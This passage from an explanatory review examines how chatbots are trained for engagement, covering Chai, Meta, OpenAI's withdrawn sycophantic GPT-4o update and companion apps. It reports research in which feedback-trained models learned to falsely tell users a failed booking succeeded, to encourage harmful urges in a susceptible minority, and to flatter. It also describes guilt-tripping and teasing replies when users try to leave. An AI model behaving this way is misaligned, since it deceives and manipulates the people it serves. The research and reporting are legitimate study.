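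| Offers to go through the causes | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.700 | 0.725 | 0.750 |

The corrected formula wins if engagement has no weight, but loses once that weight, w, is above 0.25. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants unhelpful answers. Users whose problem is solved have little reason to write again, and their silence counts as a failure in the score.

The choice of measure matters as much as its weight. Suppose p is instead the probability that the user returns next week, and that it is 0.6 after the corrected formula and 0.5 after the other reply. The corrected formula then scores higher at every weight. For a tool, return visits are probably a better target than conversation length, although people can return for flattery or out of loneliness.

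Data from real users suggest that the number of sessions and their length can conflict as measures of engagement. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examines users of Microsoft's social chatbot Zo. The 10% of users with the most sessions had shorter sessions than average, and the 10% with the longest sessions had fewer sessions than average. These are correlations, so they don't show that shortening a conversation would bring users back.

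### The precedent of ranked feeds

Social media companies used engagement as a target long before chatbot companies did. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the algorithm's choices with what users said they wanted. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm selected and the ten latest from accounts the person followed, then asked the person about all of them in random order. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Users wanted the algorithm's selection slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but wanted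 its political tweets less (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted reduced the anger. It also made the selection less partisan, but mainly by showing fewer tweets from the other political side.

It is less clear that such feeds change people for long. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds and found no significant effect on political polarisation over up to three months. The evidence for a mismatch between engagement and stated wishes has held up better. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their stated values, with an average correlation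 of 0.30, but the algorithm promoted posts that tended to go against them, with a correlation of −0.15. A likely reason is that people reply to posts they object to, and X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, though Epstein and colleagues have not tested this experimentally. A chatbot company has more freedom because its model can generate whatever wording scores best, whereas a feed can only rank existing posts.

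### Gaining by changing the user

A system can raise its score by giving people more of what they already respond to or, in theory, by changing what they respond to. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger and his colleagues (2020) called the general problem auto-induced distributional shift, in which a learning system improves its results by changing the inputs it receives later. In a feed or a chatbot, those inputs come from users. Micah Carroll and his colleagues studied the same incentive in recommender systems. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) connects this work with chatbots.

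The incentive depends on how far ahead the system's training looks. Suppose a companion chatbot will have ten sessions with a man who likes to talk about his hobbies, and that each such session scores 0.6. It could instead spend three sessions drawing him into talking about his worries, which scores only 0.4 at first. After that he prefers confiding in the chatbot to anything else, and each session scores 0.9. The totals are

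hobbies throughout: 10 × 0.6 = 6.0

worries throughout: 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.5

A program trained to maximise each session separately would stay with the hobbies, since 0.6 is more than 0.4. A program trained to maximise the total across sessions would change his preferences, and neither program's training target includes whether he is better off.

A ban on changing users' preferences would be too broad, because good teachers and friends also change people's preferences. A better test might be whether the user would endorse the change both before and after it happens, but a company can't tell this from message logs. Williams and colleagues doubt that any proposed solution is sufficient without unrealistic assumptions.

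There is also little direct evidence that any chatbot has learned to cultivate its users over many sessions. Nie and colleagues trained Meta's characters on one reply at a time. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but this was unstable and did not produce significantly more harmful behaviour than training over one or two.

Training on single replies does not remove the incentive entirely, because companies also choose between finished models. A company that keeps whichever model brings back the most users after a month selects for anything that brings them back, including changes in their preferences. This selection is much weaker than training, since a company compares a handful of models in live tests but very large numbers of replies in training. Recommender companies already train directly for users' later behaviour. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization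 through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, which the company judged partly by total time spent and by how many people were active each day, week and month.

### Longer conversations on the Chai app

The clearest early test of engagement optimisation on a chatbot came from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) calls engagement and entertainment the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot.

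The chatbot was GPT-J, an open language model that the researchers had trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. For each message it wrote four possible replies, and a small reward model chose which one to send. They trained the reward model on past replies labelled by what the user did next. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote anything afterwards, so the last reply in every conversation counted as a failure, even if the user had stopped to go to bed.

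In one test, a reward model trained on 12 million labelled replies lengthened the average conversation by 51%. Using ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the improvement, while making the reward model ten times as large added about five.

Irvine and colleagues then compared three reward models over thirty days, each with a separate group of new users. One predicted whether the user would continue, one whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another version, and one whether both would happen. These are the changes compared with the same chatbot without a reward model:

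| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The increases in returning users are relative, and each is uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points. If 10% of new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise that share to about 13%.

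The reward model that lengthened conversations the most produced the smallest increase in returning users. Avoiding replies that users disliked barely affected conversation length but doubled the gain in return visits. Many users seem to have come back because they considered the replies better, not because the chatbot kept them from leaving.

The tests show that choosing replies for engagement increases use. They don't show whether the extra use was good for people, because the company did not measure wellbeing. They don't establish conditioning either, because Irvine and colleagues did not vary what any reward depended on or test whether the change in behaviour lasted. Convenience also affects these measures, since adding one second of delay to each reply shortened conversations by 3%.

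### Meta's characters and the farewell problem

Irvine and colleagues hoped to go further and retrain both the chatbot and the reward model repeatedly on the latest conversations. Nie and colleagues describe such a cycle at Meta, with fifteen versions of a model. Their stated goal is to improve the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth measures how regularly people use the characters, and depth measures how much those users interact with them.

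Paid annotators provided the main training signal by choosing the more engaging of two replies. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight versions of the model for a week each, typically sending 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the old one. Seven of them increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Some of these gains came from ordinary improvements. Letting the characters generate images when users asked raised breadth by 1.7% in one test. Unnecessary refusals fell from over 20% of replies to under 5% in users' conversations. Replies also became more positive and less preachy, which could mean they were more pleasant, more flattering or both.

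The reward model scored the twelfth version's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time in users' conversations, but the version failed when real people used it, and depth fell by 2.9%. The training had produced replies that scored well without being more engaging, including many with emojis. After that, Meta treated very high rates as a warning and aimed to keep them below 65%.

Nie and colleagues used predictions of users' reactions only to help choose examples for the model to imitate, rather than training on the predictions directly. They had noticed that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, so a model trained on these ratings could learn to flatter. Their approach reduces the pressure on the model to please users but doesn't remove it, and the annotators were themselves choosing replies for how engaging they were.

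Another team at Meta did train directly on a reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that people can attach to a reply from the company's assistant, Meta AI. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, combined it with others for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the assistant in a live test with at least a million prompts each:

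| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The assistant became more cheerful and began to end conversations for no reason. Users often give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The number of hearts rose most in role play, relationship support and companionship. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

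Han and colleagues chose hearts from users as a training signal partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were slightly more likely to be active in the second week. The training produced an assistant that kept saying goodbye, which is good evidence that training on users' approval doesn't always make a chatbot try to prolong conversations. What a model learns depends on what correlates with the signal in the data, which may have little to do with why the company chose that signal.

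### Models that target a susceptible minority

Average results can also hide what happens to a few users. Williams and colleagues trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started mainly from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. After each round of conversations, they adjusted the model towards replies that had received a thumbs-up and away from those with a thumbs-down.

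In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed out of their sight. Users tended to rate the model badly if it mentioned the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked to the model as a therapist and described an urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When these users rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage them.

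Most real people would not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy setting with only 2% of users who did. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave the others appropriate advice. An invented example shows why training favours this. Suppose most users rate careful advice at 0.8 and encouragement at 0.1, while the susceptible 2% rate careful advice at 0.2 and encouragement at 0.9. The average ratings are

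careful advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.788

encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116

encouragement only for the susceptible: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

Targeting gives the highest average, so training moves towards it if the model can tell the two groups apart. The average is only 0.014 higher than with careful advice for everyone, and a company could easily mistake that difference for a small general improvement in an A/B test. The standard sycophancy and toxicity tests that Williams and colleagues used did not detect the change either.

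Attempts to prevent the harmful behaviour worked only partly. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training material. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. But in the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

The obvious weakness of these experiments is that no real people took part. The susceptible users also came with descriptions suggesting they were gullible, which made them easy to identify, although Williams and colleagues report that the effect did not depend on this cue. The experiments show that a model can learn through training to identify and exploit a small group of users who reward bad advice, but not how large that group is among real users or whether any commercial model has learned to do this.

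### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On Friday 25 April 2025, five months after Williams and colleagues published, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, which showed some of the same problem with real users. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. People soon complained that the new version praised them absurdly, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore an earlier one.

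*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes OpenAI's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

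Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. However, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI released the update based on those results and later said this was "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said the version OpenAI chose, known internally as HH, had stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that HH was too eager to validate users and to keep the conversation going.

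The new thumbs signal probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI went back to a version from March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic. In March, he had also started to receive strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. OpenAI has not published a comparison of otherwise identical models with and without the signal, which would show how much it mattered.

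OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less, and some complained that it was colder. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer model was not connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo kept daily use as a business target, with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Around the same time, OpenAI began to let people choose a friendlier personality for the chatbot.

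### How a company earns its money

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This defence is reasonable, as the spreadsheet example suggests, but it is less convincing for HH, which brought people back more often but which OpenAI withdrew within days.

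A company's incentive to prolong conversations with its chatbot depends on who pays. Suppose, with invented prices, that each reply costs the company one cent to produce. The company keeps $17 from a subscriber who pays $20 a month and receives 300 replies, and $5 from one who receives 1,500. As long as both renew, it earns more from the lighter user. If the chatbot is instead free and advertisements bring in two cents per reply, the company keeps $3 from the lighter user and $15 from the heavier one.

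A company that sells advertising in its chatbot can earn more from each extra message, while one that charges a flat subscription earns more when users renew. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes the same advertising incentive on social media, where platforms maximise use to show more advertisements. Chatbots can place advertisements inside the conversation. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, point to trials of sponsored follow-up questions in AI search, which give a company a direct reason to end an answer with another question.

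A company that sells subscriptions and carries no advertisements can still have good reasons to train on what users like. People may renew because they are attached to a companion. A company that makes a loss on heavy users today may still want them, since large numbers of active users help it to raise money and to sell subscriptions later. Users' reactions are also free training data, as Williams and colleagues note, whereas annotators have to be paid.

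### Intended and unintended effects

Shi and colleagues distinguish intentional manipulation, such as training a model to maximise screen time, from manipulation that is a by-product of choices made for other reasons. It helps to ask separately whether a company intended to increase use and whether it intended the model behaviour that increased it.

Researchers at Chai and Meta state that their goal was to increase use, but their papers don't show that anyone intended to manipulate users. Meta's team worked to reduce several habits that its training had encouraged, such as overusing emojis, and avoided training directly on thumbs ratings partly because of the risk of flattery. The assistant's farewells in the experiment with hearts were a side effect, since they worked against longer conversations.

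OpenAI's case is harder to classify. Its guidelines already prohibited sycophancy, so the flattery was a side effect of training rather than its purpose. But some of its staff objected to the model before its release, and the company went ahead because of tests that measured what users liked. That is negligence at most, unless evidence emerges that the people who approved the release expected the flattery to bring users back and wanted it for that reason.

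In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, was alarmed by how much vulnerable people trusted Replika, a companion app that used OpenAI's technology. She later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her account is good evidence that people at OpenAI knew of the danger years before the update, but not that anyone there expected this version to cause harm.

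## Chatbot behaviours that reward staying and discourage leaving

A company's training target shows what the company wanted to increase, but not which chatbot behaviours keep people talking. Critics suspect praise, affection, questions at the end of replies, unprompted messages, daily rewards and answers that vary in quality. Any of these could act as a reinforcer, but a chatbot can also keep people talking by persuading them to stay, making it awkward to leave, or being useful. Researchers have tested the effects of agreeing with users and of pressing them to stay when they say goodbye in experiments with thousands of people. There is much less evidence on most of the other behaviours.

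### Agreement in a quarrel

When someone describes a quarrel and asks whether they were wrong, a chatbot may take their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often chatbots do this and how it affects people. They gave eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, three collections of text: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal actions. Another language model judged whether each reply endorsed what the person had done.

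The models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of the Reddit posts. The human rate was zero by design, because Cheng and colleagues used only posts where other Reddit users had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The Decoder describes one writer who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. According to the top human answer, visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

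On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time. Cheng and colleagues write that the models did so 48% more often, and 49% more often across the three collections. These figures seem to be percentage-point differences, since the paper labels each model with its distance from the human rate. If so, the average model endorsed the action in about 87% of ordinary requests. Newer models have since replaced several of the eleven models tested, so current rates may differ.

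Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested the effect of such replies. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much agreement changed people's ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

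| | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, first experiment | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, second experiment | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When people wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an agreeing one. The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own quarrels than about imaginary ones.

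People also rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, reported 6% to 9% more trust in the model and were 13% more inclined to use it again. This is what one would expect if agreement is a reward. However, Cheng and colleagues measured people's intention to return after a single session, not whether they did. They also compared the agreeing chatbot with one that disapproved, so some people may have disliked the criticism rather than liked the agreement. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, and found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

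The experiments also bear on whether praise from software needs the Eliza effect to work. In the first, some people read a warm, human-like reply and others a neutral, machine-like one. In the second, some people believed a person had written the reply and others believed an AI system had. Neither difference changed how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People trusted the reply more when they thought a person had written it, but its agreement swayed them just as much when they thought an AI system had.

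People can be swayed by a chatbot's agreement without believing that it likes them, but agreement had a stronger effect on those who considered the adviser objective. Participants often described the agreeing models as "fair" or "honest" when the replies only echoed their own views, so people can also overestimate a chatbot's impartiality.

### Affection from a character

In a companion app, the user confides or flirts and the character answers with affection. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) recorded what new users saw in five popular apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) in November 2025. The characters expressed closeness and longing from the first conversation. This is a poor example of operant conditioning because users had to do little to earn the affection. Replika comes closer, because its character also expresses pleasure when the user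 buys something for it, which makes affection depend on a particular action.

In earlier research, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School found that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes chatbots that encourage people to continue by referring to "the love that we shared".

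*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines whether such talk is associated with longer conversations. Some of the people who supplied the logs had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages at a similar point. They continued over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience.

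These are correlations, and the romantic messages include the users' own. A person who has fallen in love with a chatbot will probably both say so and talk for longer, whatever the chatbot replies. To find out whether a chatbot's affection prolongs conversations, an experimenter would have to randomly vary how affectionate it is.

### Six ways to answer a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) came closer to such an experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, which concentrates on the moment when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all by searching three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg". These expressions appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those in the other two sets, which came from a wellness app called Flourish and a study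 of loneliness. The share passed 50% among the longest conversations, although a long conversation also gives such an expression more chances to appear.

They then tested how six apps respond. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages each way with a character and sent a standard goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of them independently decided which replies were manipulative and sorted these into six tactics. Some replies used more than one:

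| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Claiming to be hurt or abandoned | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
| Holding the user back | "No, you're not going" | 13% |
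| Ignoring the goodbye | Continues the conversation | 3% |

Five of the six apps used these tactics, in 37.4% of their replies on average. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a public benefit corporation, never used them. De Freitas and colleagues say this contrast supports the idea that an app's behaviour reflects what its makers want from it.

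Chai doesn't fit that explanation well, because it openly trained its chatbot for engagement yet had the lowest rate of the five. The kind of character may also matter. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and people write some characters to be clingy or possessive. Rauh and colleagues found a category of obsessive lovers on Linky. The figures are good evidence that the apps send such replies often, but not that anyone designed the replies to keep users from leaving.

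To measure the effect of these tactics, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. A message then told participants to say goodbye, and Jessie answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five tactics (all except ignoring the goodbye). Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. Those who stayed later received a small payment for the extra time, but did not know about it when they decided to stay.

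In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the two:

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something to miss | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Holding back | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
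| Pressing for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Hurt or abandoned | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than an ordinary farewell did. De Freitas and colleagues report increases of up to 14 times, but the multiple is large mainly because people sent almost nothing after an ordinary farewell. The most effective tactic, the teaser, kept people for an extra 82 seconds on average. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the teaser worked equally well after five or fifteen minutes of conversation, so it does not seem to require much of a relationship.

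### Why people stayed, and what it could cost

Expected enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In the experiment that varied the length of the conversation, the teaser raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, while expected enjoyment stayed at about 57. People's desire to continue can therefore increase, at least for a minute or two, without their expecting to enjoy it more. With the more forceful tactics, anger helped to explain why people wrote more, but not why they stayed longer. The role of anger is less certain, because people rated their feelings after any further conversation, which could itself have annoyed them. Guilt explained none of the effects.

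De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written again. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Everyone who wrote back after the teaser showed curiosity, typically by asking what Jessie wanted to say. Others argued, and one answered Jessie's plea with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". An engagement measure that counts messages would count hostile replies like this one the same as affectionate ones.

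People were also polite in 43% of these conversations. One reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough". This resembles what Nass found with desktop computers in the 1990s, which Heyselaar could not replicate in 2023. People may therefore still apply to chatbots the social habits they have dropped with older machines.

The experiment could exaggerate or understate the effect in ordinary life. Participants said goodbye because their 15 minutes were up, not because they had somewhere else to be, so they could easily stay. But they had also only just met Jessie, and guilt might work much better on someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year.

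People who read the pleading or restraining replies were much more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others. The teaser did not have this effect, although people found it more manipulative than a neutral reply. A company that watched both usage and complaints would therefore tend to drop the pleading and keep the teaser. Participants were saying what they would do with an imaginary app, not cancelling a real one, but *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) quotes a user who said that learning about manipulative goodbyes "has started to push me away from those platforms".

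### Closing questions, and what users notice

General assistants such as ChatGPT more often end an answer with a question or an offer to do more. The teaser experiment is only indirect evidence here, because Jessie withheld something and made people ask for it, whereas an assistant usually states what it is offering. Many follow-up questions are also useful. For example, an assistant can't sensibly recommend a laptop without knowing the budget. Researchers could test which closing questions are useful and which are padding by removing them at random and checking whether people complete their tasks just as well in fewer messages.

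Shi and colleagues studied whether people notice such habits. The researchers call these habits dark patterns, a term from web design for features that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make. They showed 34 regular users, all under 30, eleven pairs of chatbot replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same request, but only one contained a dark pattern. An interviewer asked the users whether anything in either reply felt manipulative.

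Only 17 of the 34 participants noticed excessive flattery, and 19 noticed padding, meaning long-winded answers or needless follow-up questions, while 31 noticed unrequested product recommendations. Simulated intimacy also drew objections from 31, but in that example a chatbot turned sexual with a 14-year-old, so the result is weak evidence of how people would react to milder affection. People who rated their knowledge of AI more highly did not consistently notice more.

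People probably recognise manipulation less often in everyday use, where nobody asks them to look for it or gives them a plain answer for comparison. Some participants also welcomed the behaviour, and one described a reply congratulating a user for giving up medication as "heart-warming". People are therefore least likely to object to the chatbot habits that most resemble good manners.

### Differences between current models

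How much flattery or false intimacy a user meets depends heavily on the model. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, compared 26 models, four of them released in September 2026. With advice from psychologists and safety specialists, they drew up rules against behaviour such as flattery, claims to have feelings, offering to replace human company and prolonging a conversation beyond what the user asked for. They tested the models on 969 opening messages that came from real conversations with ChatGPT or closely imitated them. A Claude model judged whether the replies broke the rules. Some of the results were:

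| Model | Share of checks in which it broke a rule |
|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 (xAI) | 13.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek and Qwen models | about 60% |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 67.3% |

Huang and colleagues deliberately chose messages that had led older models to break the rules, so these rates are much higher than a typical user would see. They are more useful for comparing models. Judges from OpenAI and Google produced almost the same ranking. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra also did best on 229 longer, unreleased conversations, so they are less likely to have merely learned the public test.

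xAI's models went from the worst result to the best in 19 months, so these habits are not an unavoidable feature of language models. But they do not disappear as models become more capable either. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score higher than Grok-4.7 on a general test of ability, yet broke more of the rules. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason left its rate at about 31%.

The 26 models still flattered users often, breaking the rule against it in 54% of the relevant checks. They failed more often, in 63% of checks, to disclose that they were AIs when a user seemed to be treating them as a real person. This failure is the most likely to strengthen the Eliza effect, and the newest releases improved on it the least. Huang and colleagues point out that breaking a rule means a model behaved in a way that earlier research links to risk, not that it harmed anyone.

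### Unprompted messages and daily rewards

Companion apps also try to bring people back after they have left. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) counts 428 unprompted messages in the logs of one AI companion. Users answered 96 of them (22%) within an hour, compared with 73% of the system's ordinary replies. The comparison is biased against the unprompted messages, because someone who receives an ordinary reply is already in a conversation. A better test would withhold some unprompted messages at random and check how many people write in the next hour anyway.

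That system was also restrained. For two of the events that could trigger a message, it generated more than 36,000 messages and sent only 318. Linky, by contrast, sent Rauh and colleagues dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive. Users had to find at least four settings on two screens to turn them off. Linky and Paradot also give users in-app currency for turning on notifications.

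An unprompted message works like a signal that a reward is available. It does not reinforce opening the app, because it arrives before the user opens it. The reward may be the conversation or something the app adds to it. Replika, Linky and Paradot give people in-app currency the first time they open the app each day. Linky puts this daily reward on its subscription screen, so people who collect it keep seeing the offer to subscribe.

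The same three apps assign levels to the user's relationship with a character. Certain actions raise the level, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". Parts of the relationship can also require payment. Paradot told one of the researchers that it was creating memories of their conversations, then showed a subscription offer when the researcher tried to read them. Rauh and colleagues describe these designs in detail, but they did not measure whether the designs made people use the apps more.

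### The slot-machine comparison

One of the five apps contains the variable-ratio schedule of a real slot machine. Linky lets users spend in-app currency to draw random cards, some rarer than others, and also has slot-machine games. Suppose each draw has a 2% chance of producing a rare card. A user will need 50 draws on average, but the chance of having none after 50 draws is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

and after 100 draws it is still about 0.13. No number of failures brings the next success closer, so there is never an obvious point at which to stop.

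Most of the other rewards are too regular to fit the comparison. A daily bonus resembles a fixed interval, because opening the app ten times a day earns no more than opening it once. A level that rises after a known number of actions follows a fixed ratio, although Paradot sometimes raised levels without explaining why, which would make the reward harder to predict. Agreement and affection come so readily that they are closer to a reward for every message. Behaviour learned that way is less persistent, so a user might stop seeking praise fairly quickly if the praise stopped.

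The varying quality of answers is the best candidate for a variable-ratio schedule in ordinary chat. Someone who asks for another version of a reply or a picture cannot know whether it will be better, and can try again immediately. If half of all versions are good enough, the user needs two attempts on average, and only one user in eight needs more than three. This technically fits the definition, but the schedule is far more generous than any casino's. The user may also be trying again simply to get a good picture, rather than out of a conditioned habit.

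More people came back to Chai when it selected replies that users were likely to accept. This suggests that unpredictable quality wasn't what kept people coming back, because if it were, a more reliable chatbot should lose users. But the selected replies were probably better on average as well as more consistent. A clean test would keep the average quality the same and vary only how predictable it was.

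Among the goodbye tactics, the teaser works by arousing curiosity and the others work mainly through social pressure. None is a variable schedule, but they could still condition people over time. If a character pleads until the user agrees to stay, the end of the pleading may reinforce staying, a process psychologists call negative reinforcement. De Freitas and colleagues tested only one goodbye per person, so they could not observe this. After several such goodbyes, users might give in more readily or learn to close the app without saying goodbye.

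## What happens to people over weeks of use

An experiment on a single goodbye can show that a teaser keeps people chatting for another minute, but it can't show what happens when someone talks to the same chatbot every day for a month. Attachment takes time to form, pleasure can wear off, and conditioning is by definition a lasting change. Researchers have followed chatbot users for between a week and a year, though few have compared them with people who used no chatbot.

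Several of these studies depend on the difference between liking, the pleasure taken in an experience, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a person can want something without liking it much, as when a smoker craves cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. The teaser raised curiosity but not expected enjoyment, which hints that it increased wanting without increasing liking.

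### A dial for warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran the most informative trial so far, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They asked 2,028 British adults, who matched the population in age, gender and race, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third had already used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT, and 4% did so daily.

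The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences, confides in the user and acts invested in them.

To control this, they changed the model's internal workings. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which alters them, until the last layer produces the next word. Kirk and colleagues looked for one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, that would make the model friendlier when added partway through. They trained it on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one detached. Adding the vector had to make the friendly reply more likely, and subtracting it had to make the detached reply more likely. If a is the model's list at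 the chosen layer and v is the steering vector, the model continues with

a + λv

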